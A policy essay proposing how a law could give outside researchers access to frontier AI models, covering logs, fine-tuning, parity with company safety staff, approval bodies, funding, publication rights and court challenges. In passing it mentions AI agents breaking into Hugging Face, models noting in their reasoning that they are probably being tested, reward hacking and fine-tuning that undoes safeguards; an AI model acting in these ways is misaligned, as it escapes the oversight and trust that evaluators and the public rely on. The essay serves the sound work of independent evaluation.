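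The main danger in sharing logs is to users' privacy. Records of the developer's own tests raise a different concern, because full transcripts may contain details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A mandate should treat user logs and test logs separately, because evaluators can read test transcripts without invading anyone's privacy.

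Researchers could analyse users' conversations without receiving a copy, by sending the developer a program to run on them. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined along these lines. The developer would provide made-up records in the same format as the real ones. A social scientist would write and test her program on these, and the developer would then run it on the real conversations and return the totals. To protect individuals, the developer could leave out any group with fewer than, say, 100 conversations, or add small random errors to the totals. These protections work well for common behaviour but badly for rare events. If a model did something dangerous three times, a random error of up to ten would hide it.

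A developer could also control the results by choosing the sample. It could pick a quiet week, a country with strict rules, or only conversations that passed its safety filters. Even a random sample may be too small to contain a rare but dangerous behaviour.

Researchers would need to search the whole collection of logs and choose how to sample it. As a safeguard, a mandate could require the developer to give the regulator a count and a digital fingerprint of all the records before learning which ones the researcher wanted. The researcher would then supply the random numbers that select the sample. If the developer later removed an embarrassing conversation, the fingerprint would no longer match. The developer could still leave records out at the start, so an inspector would need to compare the count with other evidence, such as the number of requests the developer billed for.

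Redaction can legitimately hide a pathogen's name, but it can also hide an admission that a safeguard failed. Each redaction should come with a reason and show how much text is missing, and someone independent should be able to read the original. Researchers should also be free to say publicly when a redaction affects their conclusions, as METR could in its November review of Anthropic's report.

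The mandate needs a separate clause for the model's written reasoning. A developer might keep only a summary, which could omit the model's statement that it was probably being tested. Existing definitions differ on which level of access includes raw reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* puts it in AL1, the lowest of three levels. Hurel and colleagues at RUSI use the same three levels but put it in AL2. If a law required only "AL1 access", a developer could cite RUSI's version and withhold the reasoning.

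Finally, a mandate would have to specify how long developers keep their logs. A developer that deleted all its logs after 30 days could truthfully answer most requests by saying it had no data. But making it keep every user's conversations for years would create the privacy risk that the other rules are meant to reduce. A reasonable compromise would require the developer to keep logs of its own tests and internal AI agents for a long time, and to preserve a limited set of users' conversations once a researcher has applied to study them.

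### Fine-tuning: what training, on what data, on which model?

Evaluators use fine-tuning to find hidden abilities and to test safeguards, and a successful test produces a more dangerous model. The researcher should therefore train a separate copy on the developer's servers, in a closed environment that only the project's members can use. The developer should delete the copy when the project no longer needs it, and the members' accounts should expire automatically.

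A reluctant developer could restrict the training method. Bucknall and Trager distinguish three:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired answers.
- Fine-tuning with a custom loss function lets the researcher decide what counts as an error.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for results.

Access to supervised fine-tuning alone is enough to test whether a few hundred bad examples undo a model's safeguards. It would be much less useful for studying whether a model learns to cheat when rewarded for high scores, because that requires reinforcement learning. The developer could also limit how much of the model the training changes, and safeguards that survive light training may still fail under heavier training.

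Bucknall and Trager want developers to explain how their fine-tuning works, so that researchers can compare results from different models. They think this information may not be very sensitive, because it describes the extra training and doesn't have to reveal how the developer built the original model. A mandate could require this explanation for every project and reserve the more powerful methods for projects that need them.

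Developers have good reason to screen harmful examples out of ordinary customers' fine-tuning data, but a safety researcher may need those examples. Suppose she submits 200 to see whether they make the model help with cyberattacks, and an automatic filter removes 190 without her knowledge. The model continues to refuse, and she wrongly reports that its safeguards are strong. A mandate should require the developer to tell her which examples it removed, and to turn the filter off if her approved project depends on them.

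The researcher also needs to know which model she is training. The developer might offer a smaller or older one, and results from it may not apply to the model the public uses. Results may also fail to apply for an innocent reason, if the developer changes the model before release.

Attestation could help here. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests on protected hardware and publishing the signed results in a public register, so that users can check they are dealing with a model that passed. A prototype worked with Llama 3.1, a model with public weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar arrangement already in Microsoft's cloud service, where a public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

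A researcher could use the same kind of check to confirm that she was starting from the model in public use. This would work only if the developer also ran the public service in protected hardware, which would be a lot to require for the sake of research. Until then, the developer could give each version a permanent identifier and declare any differences, with penalties for a false declaration.

### Parity with the developer's safety staff

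A parity rule would give outside researchers the same access as the developer's own safety staff, which would keep the list of required tools up to date. Some of the staff's tools may need little adaptation for outside use. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets staff inspect and change large models remotely.

*Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026, identifies five ways outsiders can end up with worse access than an AI company's staff. The company may never release its best model, or may release it months after staff start using it. Safeguards may block outsiders' work but not the staff's. Outsiders may face high prices or tight limits on use, or lack tools such as fine-tuning. Each could be a separate test in a parity rule.

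The essay is mostly about using AI to speed up safety research. A commenter pointed out that fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more to people who study the models themselves. For a research mandate, limits on either probably matter more than a delay of a few weeks.

Parity with bank customers is easy to check because anyone with an account can compare the bank's website with a budgeting app, but nobody outside an AI company can see the tools its staff use. Even evaluators with special access may not be free to describe it. A commenter on the essay asked whether METR could say publicly what access it had. Another, who works on METR's evaluation methods, thought some of this could be shared but did not remember the exact policy. A third pointed out that METR had disclosed its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for a pre-release test.

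It is also unclear who counts as safety staff. A company might give full access to five people and much less to the other hundred. If the law compared outside researchers with the average employee, the company could reduce their access by tightening its internal rules. The law should instead compare them with the employees who do the most similar work. It should also set a fixed minimum, as with banks, in case the company's own tools are poor.

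An inspector could check parity by submitting the same experiment from a staff account and through the researchers' interface. If the staff run finished in two hours and the researchers' run took three days, the developer would have to explain the difference. The inspector should also compare how quickly each group gets help when an experiment fails, since an employee can ask a nearby engineer while an outside researcher may wait a week for a reply to an email.

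A mandate that gives researchers parity with employees need not give them a copy of the weights. Even if some employees can download the weights, researchers can do equivalent work through an interface, with less risk of theft.

### A worked example: 40% of a study

A hypothetical social scientist wants to know whether a model refuses more requests when people write in certain dialects. She has 1,000 requests, each written in five dialects. Because the model's answers vary, she plans to run each version ten times, for a total of 50,000 runs.

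The developer approves her project and gives her an account that allows 2,000 runs a day for ten days, so she can complete 20,000 runs, or 40% of the study. The interface works throughout, so on paper she has had full access, and an uptime measure like the ones for banks would show 100%.

She could run each version four times instead of ten, but her results would be less reliable. Suppose the model refuses 5% of requests in one dialect and 5.8% in another. If the runs are independent, the full study has about a 70% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, while the reduced study has about a 35% chance. She would probably report finding no clear evidence of unequal treatment, and the developer could cite that result.

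A mandate has to address the limits on daily use and time together, because each can look reasonable alone. The daily limit multiplied by the number of days must at least equal the number of runs the study needs. Here the developer could raise the limit to 5,000 runs a day or extend the window to 25 days. The mandate should also allow for mistakes and repeats, perhaps with an extra 10%, which would raise the total from 50,000 to 55,000 runs. Runs that fail because of the developer's system should not count against the total, and each day of downtime should add a day to the window. A regulator could then measure the share of approved runs that each developer delivered. The public would learn much more from that share, 40% in this case, than from the uptime.

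Suppose the developer updates the model after the fifth day, so the researcher has 10,000 runs on the old version and 10,000 on the new one. If she tested some dialects before the update and others after it, she cannot tell whether a difference in refusals comes from the dialect or from the update. The mandate should therefore require the developer to keep the model unchanged for the whole study, along with its standing instructions, safety filters and the settings that control word selection, since a change to any of these could alter the refusal rate. The developer should also keep that version available to researchers for perhaps a year afterwards.

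If a developer needs to change a model quickly, for instance to fix a dangerous flaw, it could update the public version immediately and keep the old one running in a closed environment for approved studies. For planned changes, it could give 30 days' notice, enough for this researcher to finish her 25-day study even if the notice arrived on her first day. If the developer had to withdraw the old version altogether, it should tell her the exact time and what had changed, and give her enough runs on the new version to start again.

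## Who would approve researchers, pay for access and enforce the duty?

The most workable arrangement is probably for an independent body to approve researchers, a levy on developers to pay for it, and a public regulator to enforce its decisions. No country has built this for frontier models. The EU's procedure for platform data, which now covers ChatGPT, comes closest. Most plans that companies and campaigners proposed in 2026 concern safety evaluators and would do little to help social scientists pursue their own questions.

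### Who should approve a study?

Developers now mostly decide which researchers get access. They can decide quickly, and they know which requests would expose something sensitive, but they can also turn away a critic without giving the real reason. EU payments law took the equivalent decision away from banks and gave it to national regulators. A regulator has legal authority but may employ few people who can judge a fine-tuning proposal. An independent body created by law could hire such people and, unlike developers, would have no model to sell.

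The approving body should check applicants more closely the more harm they could do. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in false answers.

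The fairness test used 1,650 small classifiers, so it is only a hint about frontier models. Still, it suggests that a researcher comparing dialects needs plenty of runs more than she needs the weights, and nobody has to vet her as if she were handling them. The tiers could look like this, with illustrative deadlines:

| Risk | Access | Checks | Decision within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A fixed version of a released model, with enough runs | Identity, ethics approval, short study plan | 10 working days |
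| Medium | Fine-tuning in a closed environment; totals from user logs | Also a review of the project and its data protection | 30 working days |
| High | Internal activity, unreleased models, versions without safeguards | Also background checks and a security inspection | 60 working days |

Sixty working days is too long for a test before release. Groups that run these tests could qualify once, as payment firms do, and then need only a brief check for each project.

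Developers would object that a spy could pose as an academic, and that developers may know something about an applicant that the approval body does not. They should be able to submit evidence against an applicant, but the body should decide.

### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but subtler ties are common. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that this nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were all unrestricted. Transluce takes no money that gives a funder editorial control, and it had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

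SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that political critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety.

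A ban on all ties to developers would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. A better rule would prohibit equity and payments that depend on results, require evaluators to disclose all other ties publicly, and keep them off projects where they have a close personal connection. The approval body could also send groups with different backgrounds and funders to the same developer, so that the public does not have to rely on a single group.

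### Small groups and critics

A university team may still need its own university's permission after a company grants it access. *After the Award* (2026) describes a team at an American university that had won a workspace from an AI provider. University policy was to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so the lead researcher had to ask whether the team could use the workspace. This is one case, told by the researcher involved, but many universities have similar rules. If universities accepted a standard set of security and privacy documents in advance, each team would not have to start from scratch.

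Small groups could also work under a larger institution that has passed the security checks, much as small Australian firms can use sponsored accreditation. The sponsor should be responsible for security but have no say over the research question. Otherwise, a university with a large grant from a developer might decline to sponsor the developer's critics.

The approval body should not be allowed to consider whether the findings might embarrass the company. The developer needs to know how many runs a study requires and on which model, but it doesn't need to know the hypothesis. If it knew the hypothesis, it could adjust the model before the study began.

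### Who pays?

A developer can pay its evaluators directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, or at least $400 million a year between them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and tokens (the units in which developers bill for use), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A developer is unlikely to fund a sociologist whose research question is awkward for the company, and free tokens would not cover her salary.

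Pooling the money would weaken the financial link between a company and its evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund financed by frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would recruit the first contributors. A voluntary fund could start soon, but its members could stop paying after a poor financial year or an unfavorable assessment.

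A levy set by law would be more dependable. At a rate of 0.1% of revenue, a developer at the $500 million threshold in the American state laws would pay $500,000 a year, and one with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million. Guaranteed money was one reason the British open banking company overspent, so the law should cap the budget and require an audit by someone other than the approval body. Tax funding would avoid dependence on the industry, but a government could cut it after an unwelcome finding. User fees could price out researchers, much as JPMorgan's fees threatened to price out small apps.

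Computing costs vary widely between projects. If each run costs two cents, the 50,000 runs in the dialect study cost $1,000. A project that needs 13 specialised chips for 25 days, at $3 per chip per hour, costs about $23,400, and some projects would need far more. The developer could give each approved project a fixed free allowance, and the fund could pay the developer's actual costs beyond that. The limit would discourage waste, and researchers would not have to rely on computing credits that the developer could withhold from people it disliked.

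Goyal and colleagues also found that an auditor can sometimes make up for shallow access with more data and computing power. A developer that has a good reason to refuse access to internal activity could offer more runs instead. The approval body should accept this only where the extra runs make up for the missing access, because more data and computing power mostly failed to do so in the study's test for false answers.

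### Who writes the standards?

Several groups have started writing standards or guidance for AI evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of independent evaluations. A network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI (2026). The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), focuses on how to run existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. That will help new evaluators, but what developers owe them is a separate question.

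A public official could chair the group that writes the standards, with evaluators, developers, academics and security specialists as members, as in Australia's system for bank data. Evaluators working alone would probably require too much of developers, and developers would probably require too little of themselves. A separate body should judge whether developers have met the standards, because the British trustee had trouble doing both jobs. The law should also require a review of the standards, perhaps every 12 months, because a new kind of model may need a new kind of access.

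A standard for access can guarantee a stable model, enough runs and a working interface without prescribing the test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. Some people would call any standard premature for that reason, but researchers can keep debating methods under a standard that covers only access.

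### How long may a developer hold back findings?

Voluntary access is weakest when it comes to publication. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

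Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly supported editorial independence for evaluators. But in private they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Such a bar would make evaluators scarcer in a field that already has few experts, and it would prevent them from comparing companies.

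Under its newer arrangement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions within set categories, and it decides what belongs in them. How much the redactions matter depends on the subject. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers examined five redactions and thought that disclosing the material would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

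That may be a good reason, since faster competitors could increase the danger. But the public then has to trust METR's judgment, and the company that benefits from secrecy decides what stays secret. An evaluator that needs the company's goodwill may also not push hard for disclosure. METR acknowledged that the need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

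A mandate could set these terms:

- The developer gets 30 business days to review a draft, the normal maximum in the EU's code. If it does not object in that time, the researcher can publish.
- It can ask for redactions only to protect personal data, an unrepaired security flaw, information that would help someone cause serious harm, or a specific trade secret.
- An independent reader with access to the original settles disputes within ten working days.
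- The researcher can always publish her overall conclusion and explain how far it depends on the redacted material.

A developer could fairly argue that dangerous details can't be withdrawn once published, so the independent reader should be able to extend the delay for a serious flaw. During the delay, the researcher should still be allowed to announce that a flaw exists and when the details will follow.

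### Who answers for a leak?

Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. METR's procedures are unusually careful. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models. Few university departments have comparable procedures.

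PSD2 required third parties to carry insurance against losses. Insurance can cover a missing payment, but a university with $10 million of insurance could not cover the theft of a model that cost $2 billion to develop. Unlimited liability would deter careful researchers, and the developer still would not recover its loss.

Each party could instead be liable for what it controls. The developer would be liable for failures in the systems it runs, and the researcher for her own negligence, up to the amount of her required insurance. Her liability for deliberate theft would have no cap. Hurel and colleagues propose contracts that would also require a security assessment before access begins, prompt notice of any breach, and destruction of data after it ends. The cap could leave the developer with most of the loss, but the developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers,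 which researchers can accept as long as the interface works.

### Protection for researchers who act in good faith

A researcher who tests a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service, and the company could close her account or sue her. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, which proposed a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith research from lawsuits and a technical one to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. They also published an open letter asking companies to adopt both.

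Legal protections for researchers have expanded only partly since then. The US Justice Department had already told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it does not cover research outside security, such as a study of dialects. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of developers, but not outside researchers. Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow its conditions, but only for work on systemic risks.

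Companies' terms still hinder outside research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that these terms tend to become stricter over time, and that some block academics from testing models in sensitive uses such as police interviews. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would allow genuine research with ethical oversight. Companies could adopt one immediately and at little cost, but a company that wrote its own addendum could also withdraw it.

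An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so a legal safe harbour needs conditions. Researchers should avoid harming users, collect no more personal data than the study needs, and report dangerous findings to the developer before publishing them. Protection from lawsuits should cover anyone who meets these conditions, including people who never applied for special access. Protection from account suspension could require registration, because an automated system can't distinguish a researcher from a criminal by prompts alone.

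### Deadlines, appeals and fines

After approval, the developer should have perhaps ten working days to provide access. It should publish monthly figures on how long researchers waited, what share of their approved runs it delivered, and how often it delayed publication. The regulator should check some of these figures with the researchers, because experience with banks shows that companies can measure their own performance generously.

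Both a rejected researcher and the developer should be able to appeal to a panel that took no part in the first decision and must answer within 20 working days. During an appeal, access to a released model could continue, since little can go wrong, but access to a model's internals should wait because a leak can't be undone. If the panel misses its deadline, the regulator should have to explain why in public.

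Fines need to reflect the size of the company. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the $1 million maximum for a first violation in Illinois equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. But large fines take years of litigation, which is too late to help a researcher whose grant ends before the judgment.

Researchers would gain more from an equivalent of the open banking fallback, which let third parties use a bank's customer website when its dedicated interface failed. If a developer delivered less than, say, 90% of approved runs for two months in a row, its own staff could be required to run the remaining experiments on their internal tools while an inspector watched. This would take engineers away from other work, giving the developer a reason to repair the interface. It would also avoid the obvious security objection to giving outsiders staff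 accounts.

If an evaluator loses days of testing before a model's release, the regulator could make the developer replace them before launch. Only delays that the developer caused should count, because developers would worry that an evaluator could hold up a launch by complaining.

### Where a law could fail in court

American developers would probably base their first legal challenge on trade secrets. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a trade secret can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that a pesticide maker was not owed payment for data it had submitted knowing that the government might disclose them, but could be owed payment where the law had promised secrecy. Lawmakers could therefore make access a known condition of selling a frontier model. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015),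 the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a privilege that the government could grant in return for property. Developers would argue that the same reasoning applies to selling their models, while the government would argue that models are more like pesticides.

Physical access carries more legal risk. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court found that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It distinguished this from ordinary health and safety inspections. A right for researchers to work in a developer's offices looks more like the organisers' visits, so a law would be safer if it gave researchers remote access and allowed only inspectors to visit. The Court has limited inspections too, holding in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that hotel owners must have a chance to seek review before being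 punished for refusing to hand over guest records. Quick appeals would therefore protect developers and make the law less likely to be struck down.

Developers could also challenge the duty on free speech grounds. A federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that California probably could not force platforms to report on how they treat categories such as hate speech. Requiring a developer to let others run experiments is easier to defend than requiring it to publish its own view of whether its model is biased, because allowing experiments does not require the developer to express an opinion.

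The trouble over Section 1033 arose because Congress left a word undefined and did not mention a price. Such gaps are riskier now than when Congress wrote the section, because since 2024 American courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. An access law should define "researcher", list the kinds of access, specify who pays, and name the agency that enforces it. It can leave formats and performance targets to standards.

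If the approval body is private, a public agency should be able to review its decisions before they do serious harm. In 2024, an appeals court decided that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm without government review.

### Who has proposed an oversight body?

FINRA is also the model for the best-known industry proposal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar US-led standards body for AI in July 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Brokers have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version without those features would be a voluntary association that members could leave.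 In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, opposes leaving oversight to the industry.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require audits of frontier developers. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to accept evaluators inside its laboratories, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. Anthropic had set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

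In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter setting conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies: the same access as internal assessors, contact with the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also expressed support for embedded evaluators. These conditions would suit independent researchers too, but the letter is about people who assess risk from inside.

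*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a much smaller body, an independent foundation that would judge companies' answers about who controls their AI. It would not inspect weights or certify safety, and it would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund took part. The foundation could start without a new law, but it could not get researchers access to the models.

### Could voluntary access or state inspectors be enough?

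Voluntary agreements have produced the deepest access so far, and faster than any law. Companies may also agree to test one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic nearly did, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Rivals have the skills and a reason to find faults, but each also has a reason to be lenient if it expects the same in return.

SE Gyges's main objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. This is too sweeping, since METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic's evidence. But when access is voluntary, a company can still advertise its openness while choosing which researchers get access, and those it rejects have nowhere to appeal.

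Relying on state inspectors alone would be safer for the weights, because fewer people would need access to them. Inspectors also have legal powers and can keep secrets, but they answer to governments. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI safety, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. This gives outsiders a reason to want a second opinion, though it does not show that anyone changed a finding.

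Inspectors also have limited time and will spend it on the dangers their government cares about most. They might never study how models handle dialects, or a risk that no official has thought of. Inspectors could handle the most sensitive access, such as unreleased models and full weights, while independent researchers get a right to study released models through an interface. If lawmakers can pass only part of a mandate, low-risk access with a safe harbour and a right to publish would be the easiest to secure and the cheapest to run.
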